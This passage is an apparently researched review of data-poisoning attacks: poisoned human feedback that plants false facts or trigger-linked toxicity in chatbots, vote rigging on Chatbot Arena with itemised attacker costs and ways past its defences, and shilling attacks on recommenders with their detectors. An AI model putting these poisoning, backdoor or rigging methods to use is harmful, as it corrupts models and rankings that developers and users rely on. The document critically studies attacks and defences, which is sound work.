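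At a minute per conversation, one person could produce the 200 poisoned ratings for the main experiment in a little over three hours, provided the service doesn't limit ratings per account. Matching the experiment's 10% share would take far longer in a dataset of a million records, the size of the one Han and colleagues built from Meta's hearts. It would require 100,000 ratings, or almost 1,700 hours of work. The original 200 would make up only 0.02% of that dataset.

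The news experiment narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Hilel and colleagues report success rates of 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, although the table above includes a rate of 73%. With the largest amount of ordinary data they tried, 250 poisoned examples would still make up 2.4% of the total. To conclude that 250 ratings would work against a million records, we would have to extrapolate about a hundredfold and assume that all the added data would be as passive as UltraFeedback was for Zephyr.

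The training method also helped the attacker, because KTO trains the chatbot directly on the false sentence. If the developer used a reward model instead, the attack would work only if the chatbot produced the falsehood again during training. A chatbot with no prior information about wags will almost never call them jungle animals, unless the developer also uses the attacker's prompts at that stage.

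The experiments also did not filter the feedback data. The poisoned prompts for the invented facts and the news all asked the model to choose between two supplied statements, so pruning like Meta's might have removed many of them. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial developers may already have filters that stop such attacks, and they contacted the major developers before publishing.

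When a developer trains directly on a few thousand ratings, a few hundred from one person can evidently change which answers the model prefers. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on its customers' feedback could be in this position. The claim that a single user could do the same to a service with millions of users remains an extrapolation.

### Poisoning with prompts alone

A user may be able to do damage without rating anything. Training with a reward model requires prompts, and developers have taken some of these from users. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who supplies only prompts and relies on the reward model's mistakes.

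Reward models sometimes give toxic responses high scores. The attacker looks for prompts that contain a trigger (a politician's name in the main test) and lead to toxic responses that receive high scores. Training then reinforces these responses, and the chatbot gradually comes to associate the name with toxic language.

The attacker can use the chatbot but knows neither the model underneath it nor the reward model. Chen and colleagues therefore substituted GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, for the chatbot and a classifier of offensive tweets for the reward model. They prepared the prompts in two ways. In the first, they ran existing sentences through the substitutes and selected those whose responses scored high on both toxicity and reward. In the second, they put a suitable toxic sentence into the prompt and used GPT-2's gradients to find a prefix that made the model likely to repeat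 the sentence.

The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 after PPO. The researchers prompted the model with toxic Wikipedia comments, with and without the name, and a classifier rated how toxic the responses were.

| Share of prompts poisoned | Selected prompts: toxicity without / with the name | Optimised prompts: toxicity without / with the name |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.079 / 0.074 | 0.079 / 0.074 |
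| 1% | 0.109 / 0.138 | 0.078 / 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 / 0.169 | 0.131 / 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 / 0.168 | 0.134 / 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 / 0.203 | 0.129 / 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 / 0.204 | 0.139 / 0.217 |

With 1% of the prompts optimised for the attack, the name more than tripled the toxicity of the responses. This is the paper's best-known result, but the rest of the table makes it less convincing. Raising the share to 5% or 50% produced a much smaller effect. More poison shouldn't do less harm, so chance differences between training runs probably account for part of the 0.254. The table also lacks a Llama model trained on clean prompts, which would show how much of the change came from PPO itself.

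Chen and colleagues did make that comparison for three smaller models, by also training versions on randomly chosen sentences with the trigger added. The models were open replicas of GPT-3 with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on two datasets. In all six cases, optimised prompts led to more toxic responses to the trigger than clean training did. But in two of the six, the random sentences worked slightly or clearly better than the optimised prompts, and in two others the selected prompts worked less well than no attack.

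A test with other triggers gives stronger evidence that the attack works. When the trigger was "USA", "China" or "iPhone", optimised prompts made responses that followed the trigger 24% to 89% more toxic than responses without it. Random sentences changed the toxicity by between −15% and +1%. The optimised prompts do seem to work, but their effect is modest, and an attacker who used GPT-2 to prepare them couldn't predict the result.

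The researchers estimate that 2 to 10 attackers could supply 1% of the prompts. They base this on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose users contributed an average of about 38 prompts each. One percent of those training sets is 40 to 200 prompts, so by simple division two to six average users would be enough if the developer kept everything they wrote. A training set of a million prompts would require about 266 average users. A determined attacker could write far more than the average user, so the number of people is a poor measure of the effort required.

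The attack also depends on how often the reward model makes mistakes. The reward models in these experiments were small classifiers of hate speech, toxic comments or positive sentiment, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model that detects toxicity better would make their attack less effective. An attacker who only writes prompts cannot reinforce outputs that the reward model scores badly, but one who also gives ratings can try to change how it scores them.

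## Simulations of voting platforms and the price of an attack

Companies such as OpenAI and Meta publish too little about their feedback systems for outsiders to work out what an attack would cost. Public comparison sites are more open. The best known, Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), ranks language models by visitors' votes and has published enough data for researchers to simulate attacks and estimate their cost.

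The votes also become training data. The site has released collections of about 55,000, 100,000 and 140,000 votes, each vote listed with the prompt, both responses and the voter's choice. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, note that researchers use data from such open platforms to train and test reward models.

### Why the site hides the models' names

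A visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models at random and shows their answers without names. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. The site fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes to give each model a score, and ranks the models by score.

Anonymity protects the ranking because people who want to promote a model can't vote for it if they don't know which answer it wrote. The site also discards votes when a response contains a model's name, so asking the models for their names doesn't help an attacker.

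A model can often be identified from the words in its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, sent the same prompts to 22 models, 50 times each. For each prompt and target model, they trained a simple classifier that used word counts to distinguish the target's answers from the other models' answers. On ordinary English prompts, its accuracy was 92% to 96% for the seven models they list. Accuracy was higher on prompts about mathematics or code, or in languages other than English, and exceeded 95% with the best kind of prompt. The attacker needs only a list of the models on the site and query access to them, which anyone can buy.

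### 696 votes and 45,000 interactions

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's operators, who gave them a simulation platform, and did not alter the live ranking. They started from 1,670,250 real votes and added a simulated attacker who votes for the target whenever the classifier identifies it and otherwise abstains. They counted votes separately from interactions, which include every prompt the attacker submits, whether or not a vote follows.

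| Target and starting rank | Rank reached | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version), 2nd | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version), 3rd | 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th | 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th | 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

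The attacker needs so many interactions because the site chooses the models. With two of 129 models drawn at random for each battle, the target turns up in about one battle in 65, or about 692 times in 45,000 interactions.

That match suggests the published vote counts leave out the attacker's mistakes. The simulation assumes that when the target is absent, the classifier still reports it 5% of the time. Over the roughly 44,300 battles without the target, that would produce at least 2,200 votes for the wrong model. These votes shouldn't harm the attack much, since they are spread over many models. A variant in which the attacker voted at random whenever the target was absent needed about as many interactions. But the site would receive a few thousand votes from this attacker rather than 696.

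The 696 votes are 0.04% of all the votes in the simulation, but 3.5% of the 20,071 that involved this Gemini model. As in the earlier voting arithmetic, the number of honest votes on the attacker's target matters more than the total number of votes. The gap between the model and its next rival also matters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes can change the top of a ranking, so very few votes may be enough to move a model past a rival it is almost tied with.

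### What the attack would cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈N / m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per action) + (cost of recognition)

where *N* is the number of actions, *m* is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the brackets around *N* / *m* mean rounding up. Recognition is a one-off cost, which they put at no more than $440. For each prompt, the attacker buys 50 answers of up to 512 tokens from each of 30 models. At $5 per million tokens for ten commercial models and $1.80 for 20 open ones, that comes to $2.20, and the researchers used 200 prompts.

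If the site had no defences, one account could carry out the whole attack for about $440, but the site has always had some. If it allowed at most 100 interactions per account, the 45,000 interactions needed to move the Gemini model to first place would require 450 accounts.

Huang and colleagues don't give a price for an account, but others have since studied the market. Many platforms confirm a new account by sending a code to a phone, and sellers will receive the code on a throwaway number. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduces the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which lists daily prices for this service in 197 countries. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices from the index of 8 US cents for Facebook, 10 for X and 12 for Amazon. The index's own methodology page gives a typical price of about 50 cents, with wide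 variation.

An attacker needs more than a confirmed phone number to have a working account. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which prices a similar attack on X's crowdsourced fact-checks, assumes $3 a month to create and maintain each eligible account and 5 cents per rating, based on ten seconds' work at California's minimum wage.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the target | 200 prompts × $2.20 | $440 |
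| Phone confirmations | 450 × $0.10 to $0.50 | $45 to $225 |
| Maintained accounts for a month (instead of bare confirmations) | 450 × $3 | $1,350 |
| Human labour (unless automated) | 45,000 × $0.05 | $2,250 |
| New recognition data for every prompt, if the site rejects repeats | 45,000 × $2.20 | $99,000 |

If the site accepts repeated prompts, an attacker who automates the work and buys only phone confirmations would pay about $500 to $700. An attacker who hires people and maintains the accounts would pay about $4,000. Ten seconds per vote is optimistic for Chatbot Arena, where the voter has to wait for two answers. At a minute per vote, labour alone would cost $13,500.

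The limit on votes per account adds little to the cost of an attack. If the limit is daily, it adds even less, because 15 accounts could cast as many votes in a month as 450 accounts could in a day.

A ban on repeated prompts may be weaker than it looks, because the $99,000 estimate is for an attacker who has to train a new classifier for every prompt. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a single classifier on answers to 4,000 prompts. On new prompts, it picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. If the answers were as long as Huang and colleagues assume, collecting them would cost at most about $260 at the same prices. A ban on repeats might therefore add a few hundred dollars to the attacker's expenses and make the classifier somewhat less accurate. It would still stop crude attacks that send one prompt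 thousands of times.

Some of these figures are out of date. The recognition cost is based on token prices from early 2025 or before, for models that have since been replaced. This cost is proportional to the token price, so 50 answers from a model priced at $25 per million tokens would cost 64 cents instead of 13. The prices of phone confirmations change from day to day.

The site has also grown. According to Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, its text ranking now has over 5 million votes and the live site has about 300 models. They also found that the number of manipulations needed rises roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. On that basis, the attack would need about 2,100 votes instead of 696. With 300 models, the target would appear in one battle in 150, so the attacker would need about 315,000 interactions and 3,150 accounts. Confirming those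 accounts by phone would cost $315 to $1,575. This estimate is probably too high, since the honest votes are now spread over more models, but even at that price the accounts are cheap.

### Votes on pairs that leave out the target

An attacker who abstains in 64 of every 65 battles wastes most of the effort. Min and colleagues found that votes in battles without the target can also improve its rank. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for a third model against that rival lowers the rival's score, and the target may overtake it. Votes between two other models, X and Y, can help as well. If the target has often beaten X, a vote for X raises X's score, which makes the target's past wins over X count for more.

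The researchers tested two versions of the attack on about 1.7 million historical votes. In one, the attacker has the full voting history and recalculates the scores for each possible vote. In the other, the attacker sees only the public leaderboard scores and estimates each vote's effect from them. With perfect recognition and 20,000 new votes, both versions raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four for an attacker who voted only on the target.

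They then made the conditions harder. The table shows the average number of places gained by targets that started at around 92nd.

| Difficulty | Votes only on the target | Votes on any pair, full history | Votes on any pair, public scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can't identify the models in 10% of battles | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Attacker can't identify the models in 50% of battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
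| The target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Other users cast 100,000 votes meanwhile | 4 | 10 | 8 |

Having the full voting history helped surprisingly little. When recognition was poor, the attacker with only the public scores did better. Min and colleagues suggest this is because that attacker kept using the original scores, while the better-informed one updated them with votes based on wrong guesses.

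Their abstract describes improving rankings with only hundreds of new votes, which Huang and colleagues call interactions. But 20,000 votes for ten places is 2,000 per place, so "hundreds" can describe only the easier moves. Most of their targets were also far from the top, where the attack is easier.

Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, tried a simpler version on newer models, using the 140,000 votes the site released in July 2025. Their attacker votes for the target and against the three models that ranked highest at the start. To lift OpenAI's o3 from fifth to first, an attacker who voted only for o3 needed 45,800 interactions and 1,618 votes. Also voting against the leaders cut the interactions to 22,200 but raised the votes to 3,066. The attacker therefore needs about half as many accounts but casts almost twice as many dishonest votes, which the site could detect. Cho and Kim say their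 figures are useful for comparing methods and are not estimates of what an attack on the live site would take.

Cho and Kim also found that counting words identified newer models less reliably. When one of two answers to a real Arena prompt came from the target model, this method picked the right one 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 89% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fine-tuned language model raised these figures to 91% and 100%. Word counting's drop from the 95% that Huang and colleagues reported may be due more to the prompts than to the models, because they trained a separate classifier for each prompt and Cho and Kim did not.

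### One hundred votes on the live site

All of these attacks took place on researchers' own computers, but Zhao and colleagues also tried the live site. On 13 October 2024, they used a program to submit 100 prompts, collect the answers and vote. It always voted for a tie, so as not to favour any model. The program got past the site's two bot-detection services, from Cloudflare and Google.

The test shows that the site accepted automated votes, but it does not show whether they survived later filtering. It also used 100 votes, far fewer than the thousands of interactions in the simulations.

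In it, Zhao and colleagues also happened to find that two models released two days later, Yi-Lightning and a lighter version of it, each wrote 10% of the answers. Since each battle has two answers, each model appeared in about one battle in five. The site was apparently showing the new models more often to collect enough votes. At that rate, an attacker could cast 696 votes for a model in about 3,500 interactions instead of 45,000, with 35 accounts instead of 450. A developer who wanted to cheat would know the release date in advance, and the new model would have few honest votes to outweigh.

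Zhao and colleagues ran their simulation on the 55,000 released votes. When they made 10% of the data adversarial, three weak models rose from 21st to 17th, 36th to 29th and 39th to 28th. (The paper marks the last as a gain of nine places, but its ranks give eleven.) But when they replaced 10% of the votes with random ones, two of the three models also moved by five places, one up and one down. One of the models even fell two places when 1% of the data was adversarial in its favour. Rankings based on so few votes are unstable, so some of the movement in the adversarial test is probably noise too.

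### What the site has changed

By late 2024, the site limited daily votes from each internet address, removed duplicates of the most common prompts and looked for voters with unusual patterns. Huang and colleagues had told the operators about their attack in August 2024, and wrote in January 2025 that the site was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. However, Zhao and colleagues had already reported getting past a version of reCAPTCHA.

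Requiring logins means an attacker has to pay for accounts, but the prices above suggest that accounts cost little. In 2026, Fleisig and colleagues still describe verified logins as something a site might require, so the site may not yet require them of everyone. They also recommend stopping people from viewing many battles without voting, which would hinder an attacker who votes only on the target but not one who votes on every pair.

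### From a ranking to a training set

Getting false votes recorded costs about the same whether the attacker wants to change a ranking or a reward model. In one respect the reward model is an easier target, because it learns from the text of the answers and the attacker doesn't need to know which models wrote them. The attacker can write a prompt on the chosen subject, read both answers and vote for the worse one. Most battles could then yield a poisoned preference pair, instead of one in 65, if one of the two answers has the quality the attacker wants to reward.

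However, most votes never reach a public dataset. Suppose a site releases a random 140,000 of its 5 million votes, or 2.8%. Rando and Tramèr needed about 2,100 poisoned conversations to plant their backdoor with PPO. To get that many false votes into the release, an attacker would have to cast about 75,000. That would take 750 accounts and, at 5 cents a vote, $3,750 of labour. The 2,100 would make up only 1.5% of the dataset, compared with 5% in the original experiment. They might not be enough if the share matters more than the count. The site's filters could also remove some of the false votes.

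Votes meant to move a ranking would have little effect on such a dataset. About 20 of the 696 votes for Gemini would be in the release, and they would cover unrelated subjects and have little in common except Gemini's style.

Fleisig and colleagues describe another attack that needs no false votes and could affect later uses of the data. The attacker finds a kind of prompt that the target model handles well, submits many of them and votes honestly. In simulations on about 100,000 votes, adding up to 10,000 votes in a well-chosen language raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 had some effect. Anyone who later reused the site's prompts to test other models would get results that favoured models similar to the target. A reward model trained on the votes would likewise get too many examples of one kind, all correctly labelled.

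These gains may be exaggerated. The researchers picked each model's best language among those with at least 20 battles, then added copies of existing battles in that language. With as few as 20 battles, a model can come out on top by luck, and copying those battles gives the lucky results more weight. Real votes on new Hungarian prompts might not favour the same model.

We can infer very little about the number of votes needed to change a trained model from the number needed to change a ranking. A ranking gives each model a single score, and the formula is public. An attacker can download past votes, add false ones and calculate the new ranking before casting any votes. During the attack, the attacker can see on the leaderboard whether it is working and stop as soon as the target model has moved up a place.

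An outsider can't do this with a reward model, because its training data and settings are private. The reward model can also learn something other than what the attacker intended from a vote. If the attacker votes for an answer because it praises a company, and that answer is also longer, the reward model may learn to favour long answers instead.

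## Attacks on recommender systems and how model training differs

Recommender systems fall between public rankings and reward models in how much an outsider can see. Customers' ratings are often public, and anyone with an account can see the system's recommendations, but the operator keeps the algorithm and its settings private. Researchers have studied attacks on these systems for more than two decades, usually assuming an attacker who can only open accounts and rate items.

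The basic attack is shilling, in which an attacker adds fake user profiles to the system to promote or demote an item. Each profile gives the target item the highest or lowest possible rating. It also rates other items, called fillers, to make the fake user appear to have ordinary tastes.

### How a fake profile works

Many older recommenders compare users with each other. To predict what Alice will think of a book, the system finds people who have rated it and whose past ratings resemble hers. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) gives an example in which the reader most like Alice disliked a book, so the system predicted that she would rate it 2 out of 5. The book's author then added three fake profiles, all of which rated it 5. One of them resembled Alice more closely than any real reader did, so the prediction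 rose to 5.

The filler ratings determine which real users a fake profile resembles, so the attacks differ mainly in how the attacker chooses those ratings. Mobasher and colleagues separate the effort of learning about the system and its users (knowledge cost) from the effort of submitting the ratings (execution cost).

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Ratings given to the other items |
|---|---|---|
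| Random | The average and spread of all ratings on the site | Random numbers around the site's average |
| Average | The average rating of each item | Random numbers around each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Which items are bestsellers | The maximum for bestsellers, random for the rest |
| Segment | A few items that the intended audience likes | The maximum for those items, the minimum for the rest |
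| Favourite item | Everything a particular user likes | The maximum for those items, the minimum for the rest |

The bandwagon attack needs no data from the site, because anyone can find out which books sell well. The segment attack needs little more knowledge. Someone selling a children's fantasy novel could give top ratings to both that novel and the Harry Potter books to reach readers who like Harry Potter. The favourite-item attack requires too much knowledge to be practical, but Mobasher and colleagues include it to show how well an attack on one user could work.

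### What the item averages are worth

The random and average attacks come from *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004). Lam and Riedl tested both attacks on about a million ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. They added 25 to 100 fake users and tried to promote 22 films. The table shows how much the predicted ratings of these films rose, on a scale from 1 to 5.

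| Fake users | Comparing users: random / average attack | Comparing items: random / average attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 / 1.03 | 0.03 / 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.67 / 1.19 | 0.05 / 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.83 / 1.30 | 0.07 / 0.47 |

When the system compared users, 25 fake users whose ratings followed each film's average had a larger effect than 100 whose ratings didn't. MovieLens displayed those averages to everyone, so an attacker could look them up and use at least three-quarters fewer accounts. The saving is smaller if we count how often the target films reached a user's top 40 recommendations, where it would take between 50 and 100 fake users who ignored the averages to match 25 who followed them. With 100 fake users who followed the averages, the average number of the 22 target films in a user's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.

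The last column is for an algorithm that compares items instead of users. It predicts Alice's rating for a film from her own ratings of films that other people have rated similarly. This algorithm was much harder to attack because fake users can change which films count as similar but not Alice's own ratings. One attack that used 100 fake users with random filler ratings to demote the target films instead made them appear in people's top 40 more than three times as often. Lam and Riedl could not explain why. An attacker who knew only that the site recommended films, and not which algorithm it used, could have promoted a competitor's films by accident.

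As with preference data, the poison share depends heavily on what we count. A hundred fake users are 1.3% of this user base, but each rated all 3,404 films, so together they contributed about 340,000 ratings, or a quarter of the final total.

Obscure films were the easiest to push into the recommendations of the algorithm that compares users. That algorithm bases each prediction on at most 20 people who have rated the film. If only seven real users have rated it, fake users can fill at least 13 of those places. This is consistent with the voting arithmetic for preference pairs.

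Item-based algorithms, which compare items rather than users, are more vulnerable than they first seemed. In 2005, Mobasher and colleagues designed the segment attack against these algorithms and found that it worked, although the average and bandwagon attacks did not. In *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), the same group concluded that both user-based and item-based algorithms are highly vulnerable to particular attacks, and that hybrid systems may be more robust.

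### Attacks with 30% of the ratings

Modern recommenders often use neural networks. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack on them and tests how much it depends on access to the rating data. (This is not the Huang who studied Chatbot Arena.) The attacker trains a substitute recommender on whatever ratings are available, biases it towards recommending the target, and uses it to find items that a new user who liked the target would probably also have rated. Those items become the fillers for a fake user, which the attacker adds to the data before repeating the process.

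The researchers used a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users and a million ratings. They added about 300 fake users, or 5%, each of whom rated the target film and up to 30 others. The table gives the hit ratio, which is the share of real users whose top ten recommendations included the target film. Without an attack, the hit ratio was 0.0017.

| What the attacker could see | Attack with a substitute network | Bandwagon | Attack designed for an older algorithm | Random |
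|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.0099 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0069 |
| 30% of the ratings | 0.0092 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0069 |
| All ratings by 30% of users | 0.0091 | 0.0057 | 0.0035 | 0.0069 |

The attack that used a substitute network lost less than a tenth of its effect when the attacker could see only 30% of the ratings. The bandwagon attack lost about a third, because this version estimated each film's popularity from the visible ratings. The attack designed for matrix factorisation, an older algorithm, did worse than random filler ratings even with all the data, and much worse with 30%, although random filler requires no knowledge of the system.

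These results come from only five target films, so small differences, such as 0.0099 versus 0.0092, may not mean much. The hit ratios are also tiny. A rise from 0.0017 to 0.0099 means that about 50 more people out of 6,040 would have seen the film in their top ten, or one for roughly every six fake accounts. With random filler ratings, the same 300 accounts would have reached about 31 people, so most of the effect came from having that many accounts that liked the film.

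Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the data but assumed the wrong number of network layers. This lowered the hit ratio from 0.0151 to 0.0150 on a smaller MovieLens dataset. Hiding a network's architecture likewise gave little protection in the classifier experiments with the FAIL scheme. In both cases, though, the attacker's substitute model was fairly similar to the real one.

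### Promoting an item through a more popular one

An attacker who needs fake users equal to 5% of the user base is unlikely to succeed against a site with millions of customers. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed to need fewer. The attacker promotes the target item indirectly, by looking for a second item that is easier to recommend to the intended audience. The fake users promote this second item and also interact with the target, so that the system learns to associate the two. The paper calls the second item a trigger, but the system recommends it, whereas a user has to type the trigger in a language model backdoor.

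In the attack by Mao and colleagues, the attacker sees half of the data and doesn't know the algorithm, so they use a simple recommender as a substitute. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings with about 22,000 users, five fake accounts raised the share of target users who had the promoted book in their top 20 from zero to 0.38%, and ten raised it to 1.14%. An earlier attack with the same number of accounts achieved nothing. Mao and colleagues describe five accounts as 0.05% of the user base because they count only the half that the attacker can see.

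The attack also worked on two neural recommenders that the attacker had not used as a substitute. On each, ten accounts put the book in the top 20 for 0.76% of target users, two-thirds of the rate on the original model.

But these percentages represent very few recommendations. All the rates in this test are multiples of one in 1,050, which suggests that the researchers counted about 1,050 target users, perhaps over several runs, and that 0.38% was four users. On one of the neural recommenders, five accounts reached only one user. In the MovieLens data, 0.05% was a single fake account. It appeared to raise the target's rate from 5.8% to 6.2%, but the rates in two sets of results without an attack differed by more than that (5.4% and 5.8%), so the increase may be due to chance.

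The attack also works best when the target users have similar tastes. When Mao and colleagues chose the target users at random, five accounts reached only about 0.01% of them on the simple recommender, although ten reached 0.40%. The researchers warn against treating the results as evidence about large commercial platforms, but their experiments show that an attacker can sometimes have a measurable effect with far fewer accounts than the 1% that earlier studies considered necessary.

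### How detectors recognise fake profiles

Lam and Riedl's fake users would have been easy to find. The average real user in their data had rated 134 films and each fake user had rated 3,404, so an operator who sorted users by number of ratings would have seen the fake ones at the top. An operator who monitored only prediction accuracy would have been less likely to notice the attacks, since none of them increased the average error by more than 0.023 points.

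Better detectors calculate several features for each user. One common feature takes each of the user's ratings and computes

|rating − the item's average| / number of ratings the item has

and then averages the results over all the items the user has rated. Suppose a film has an average of 2 and a fake user gives it a 5. If the film has four ratings, the result is 3/4, or 0.75. If it has 400, the result is 0.0075. The feature therefore responds most to extreme ratings of obscure items, which are also the items that are easiest to promote.

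Another feature is the gap between a user's highest rating and the average of all their other ratings. A segment attack that uses only fives and ones produces a gap of 4, the largest possible on a five-point scale, while real users have more varied opinions. *Shilling Attack Detection* instead proposes clustering profiles by their filler ratings, which can expose fake users as a group.

Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on five features of 300 real and 300 fake users. They then looked for items to which several suspects had given the top rating, treated these as the likely targets, and cleared the suspects who had not given any of them the top rating. The table shows the results on the smaller MovieLens dataset, with 943 real users and 5% fake ones. The hit ratio without an attack was 0.0025.

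| Attack | Fake users missed | Real users wrongly removed | Hit ratio without / with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 0.0078 / 0.0020 |
| Bandwagon | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.0081 / 0.0019 |
| Designed for an older algorithm | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.0090 / 0.0031 |
| With a substitute network | 23.4% | 12.9% | 0.0151 / 0.0067 |

The detector almost completely stopped the simpler attacks. Against the attack that used a substitute network, it roughly halved the hit ratio and removed about 120 real users while catching 36 fake ones. But when 1% of users were fake instead of 5%, the detector reduced this attack's hit ratio to 0.0029, no better than the random attack's.

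Knowing the ratings therefore made the attacker's fake users harder to detect as well as more effective. RankPoison's reward model seemed to help its attacker in a similar way, by limiting the side effects of the flipped labels. The test also favored the defender, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each attack on known examples of that attack. A real operator would rarely have 300 confirmed fake users from the attack it was trying to detect.

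Mao and colleagues tested a published detector on IndirectAD, a very small attack, and measured its AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored at most 0.22, which means it usually rated the fake users as less suspicious than the real ones. Mao and colleagues interpret the low score as a sign that the attack is hard to detect, but an operator who noticed the pattern could reverse the ranking and get an AUC of at least 0.78.

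A second detector, based on how often pairs of items occur together, scored 0.72 with ten fake users and 0.67 with five. These scores are better than chance, but the detector is of limited practical use. If it flagged the most suspicious 1% of 11,000 users, at least 100 of the 110 flagged users would be real customers.

### Shared weights and delayed results

Training a language model differs from training a recommender in several ways, some of which help an attacker. One difference is how far the effect of a false judgement spreads. In a recommender that compares users, a fake rating for a film mainly affects predictions for that film. A neural recommender shares some weights across the whole catalogue but keeps a separate list of numbers for each film. A language model has no separate entry for each film or company, so training on a false preference changes weights that the model also uses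 to answer other questions.

This makes it harder to predict how much effort an attack will take, but doesn't clearly raise or lower that effort. A false label can affect the model's responses to many prompts that the attacker never wrote, but in the PoisonBench experiments the same amount of poisoned data worked well for one target and barely at all for another. A shilling attacker can expect more consistent results, at least against the older recommender algorithms.

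This spread of effects makes clumsy attacks easier to detect, because their side effects can show up in ordinary tests. In *RLHFPoison*, for example, the model gave more harmful answers after labels were flipped at random. A narrow attack, such as planting false facts in *LLM Hypnosis*, may have no side effects that ordinary tests would catch.

Language model attackers also have to wait longer to see results. Someone promoting a film on a recommender system can check from an ordinary account whether the film is recommended, and add fake users until it is. After rating a chatbot's answers, however, an attacker may have to wait months for the next model. That model will also differ from the old one in many other ways, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a change came from the poison.

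To be reasonably sure of success, an attacker who doesn't know when to stop has to submit more false ratings than the attack requires. The extra ratings also make the attack easier to detect. If it fails, the attacker learns little about what to change.

### Who writes the content and who uses it

Someone attacking a film recommender only has to add ratings, because the films are already in the catalogue and stay there whether or not the attack works. A chatbot user must first get the model to produce the response they want to reward. This extra step takes more effort and made attacks by ordinary users much weaker.

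An attacker who contributes a dataset, however, needs fewer resources than a shilling attacker if developers accept the dataset. The contributor can write both responses in a preference pair and put the false statement directly into the training data, while a shilling attacker can't write what other customers read.

Either way, the attacker leaves text behind. A reviewer can't tell much from a film rating of 5, but when a thumbs-up follows a strange prompt and a false statement, the reviewer can at least check the statement. This makes attacks easier to detect in principle, although a person or program has to read the conversations. An attacker who uses another language model to generate thousands of varied prompts will also be harder to catch than one who sends the same prompt repeatedly.

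A chatbot developer may also not use an attacker's ratings at all. Recommenders of the kind in these experiments are built almost entirely from users' ratings, so every fake rating affects them unless the operator filters it out.

If a developer trains on a random tenth of its ratings, an attacker who wants 200 false ratings in the training data has to submit about 2,000. That leaves ten times as many suspicious records on the developer's servers as if every rating were used. The attacker usually doesn't know what fraction the developer uses, and it may be zero.

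### Tests and competing signals

Operators of recommender systems and chatbots can test a new version before releasing it. These tests are likely to catch broad damage, such as poor film recommendations or a chatbot's lost ability to write code. This makes broad attacks on chatbots harder, since developers typically run many evaluations before a launch.

Narrow attacks are easier to detect in a recommender than in a language model, because a recommender's catalogue is finite. MovieLens could compare how often it recommends each of its 3,404 films before and after an update, and investigate any that rose suddenly. A chatbot's developer can't check everything the model might say. The developer can test what it says about well-known companies, for example, but could miss an attack on a small one. A backdoor in a language model is even harder to detect than a narrow attack.

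Chatbot training also combines outsiders' judgements with other signals. The algorithms in the recommender experiments learned only from users' ratings or other interactions, whereas Meta's training on hearts also used helpfulness and safety scores.

Suppose the three reward models use the same scale, and the heart and safety models each have a weight of 0.3. Poisoned hearts lead the heart model to score the attacker's preferred response 2 points above another response. If the other two models score both responses equally, the attacker's response wins by 0.6 points. If the safety model instead scores it 3 points lower than the other response, that subtracts 0.9 points and the attacker's response loses.

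Competing signals therefore hinder harmful attacks much more than commercial ones. A safety model is likely to penalise instructions for making a weapon but unlikely to score one brand of running shoe above another. Using several reward models also helps the developer detect attacks, since a response that scores very high with one model and very low with another is worth checking. This check, too, will catch dangerous responses more often than ones that promote a brand.

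### What a single thumbs-up reveals

Most shilling detectors depend on a user's history. Each of Huang and colleagues' fake users rated up to 30 films besides the target, and the detector recognised many of the fake users from these ratings. An attacker can't leave the extra ratings out, because without them the recommender can't match the fake user to similar real ones.

An attacker who rates chatbot responses does not need to add filler ratings. Under KTO, a single thumbs-up on one response is a complete training example, even if the user has never rated anything else. The attack therefore takes less effort, because the attacker can submit only false ratings instead of spending most of the effort on making a profile look normal.

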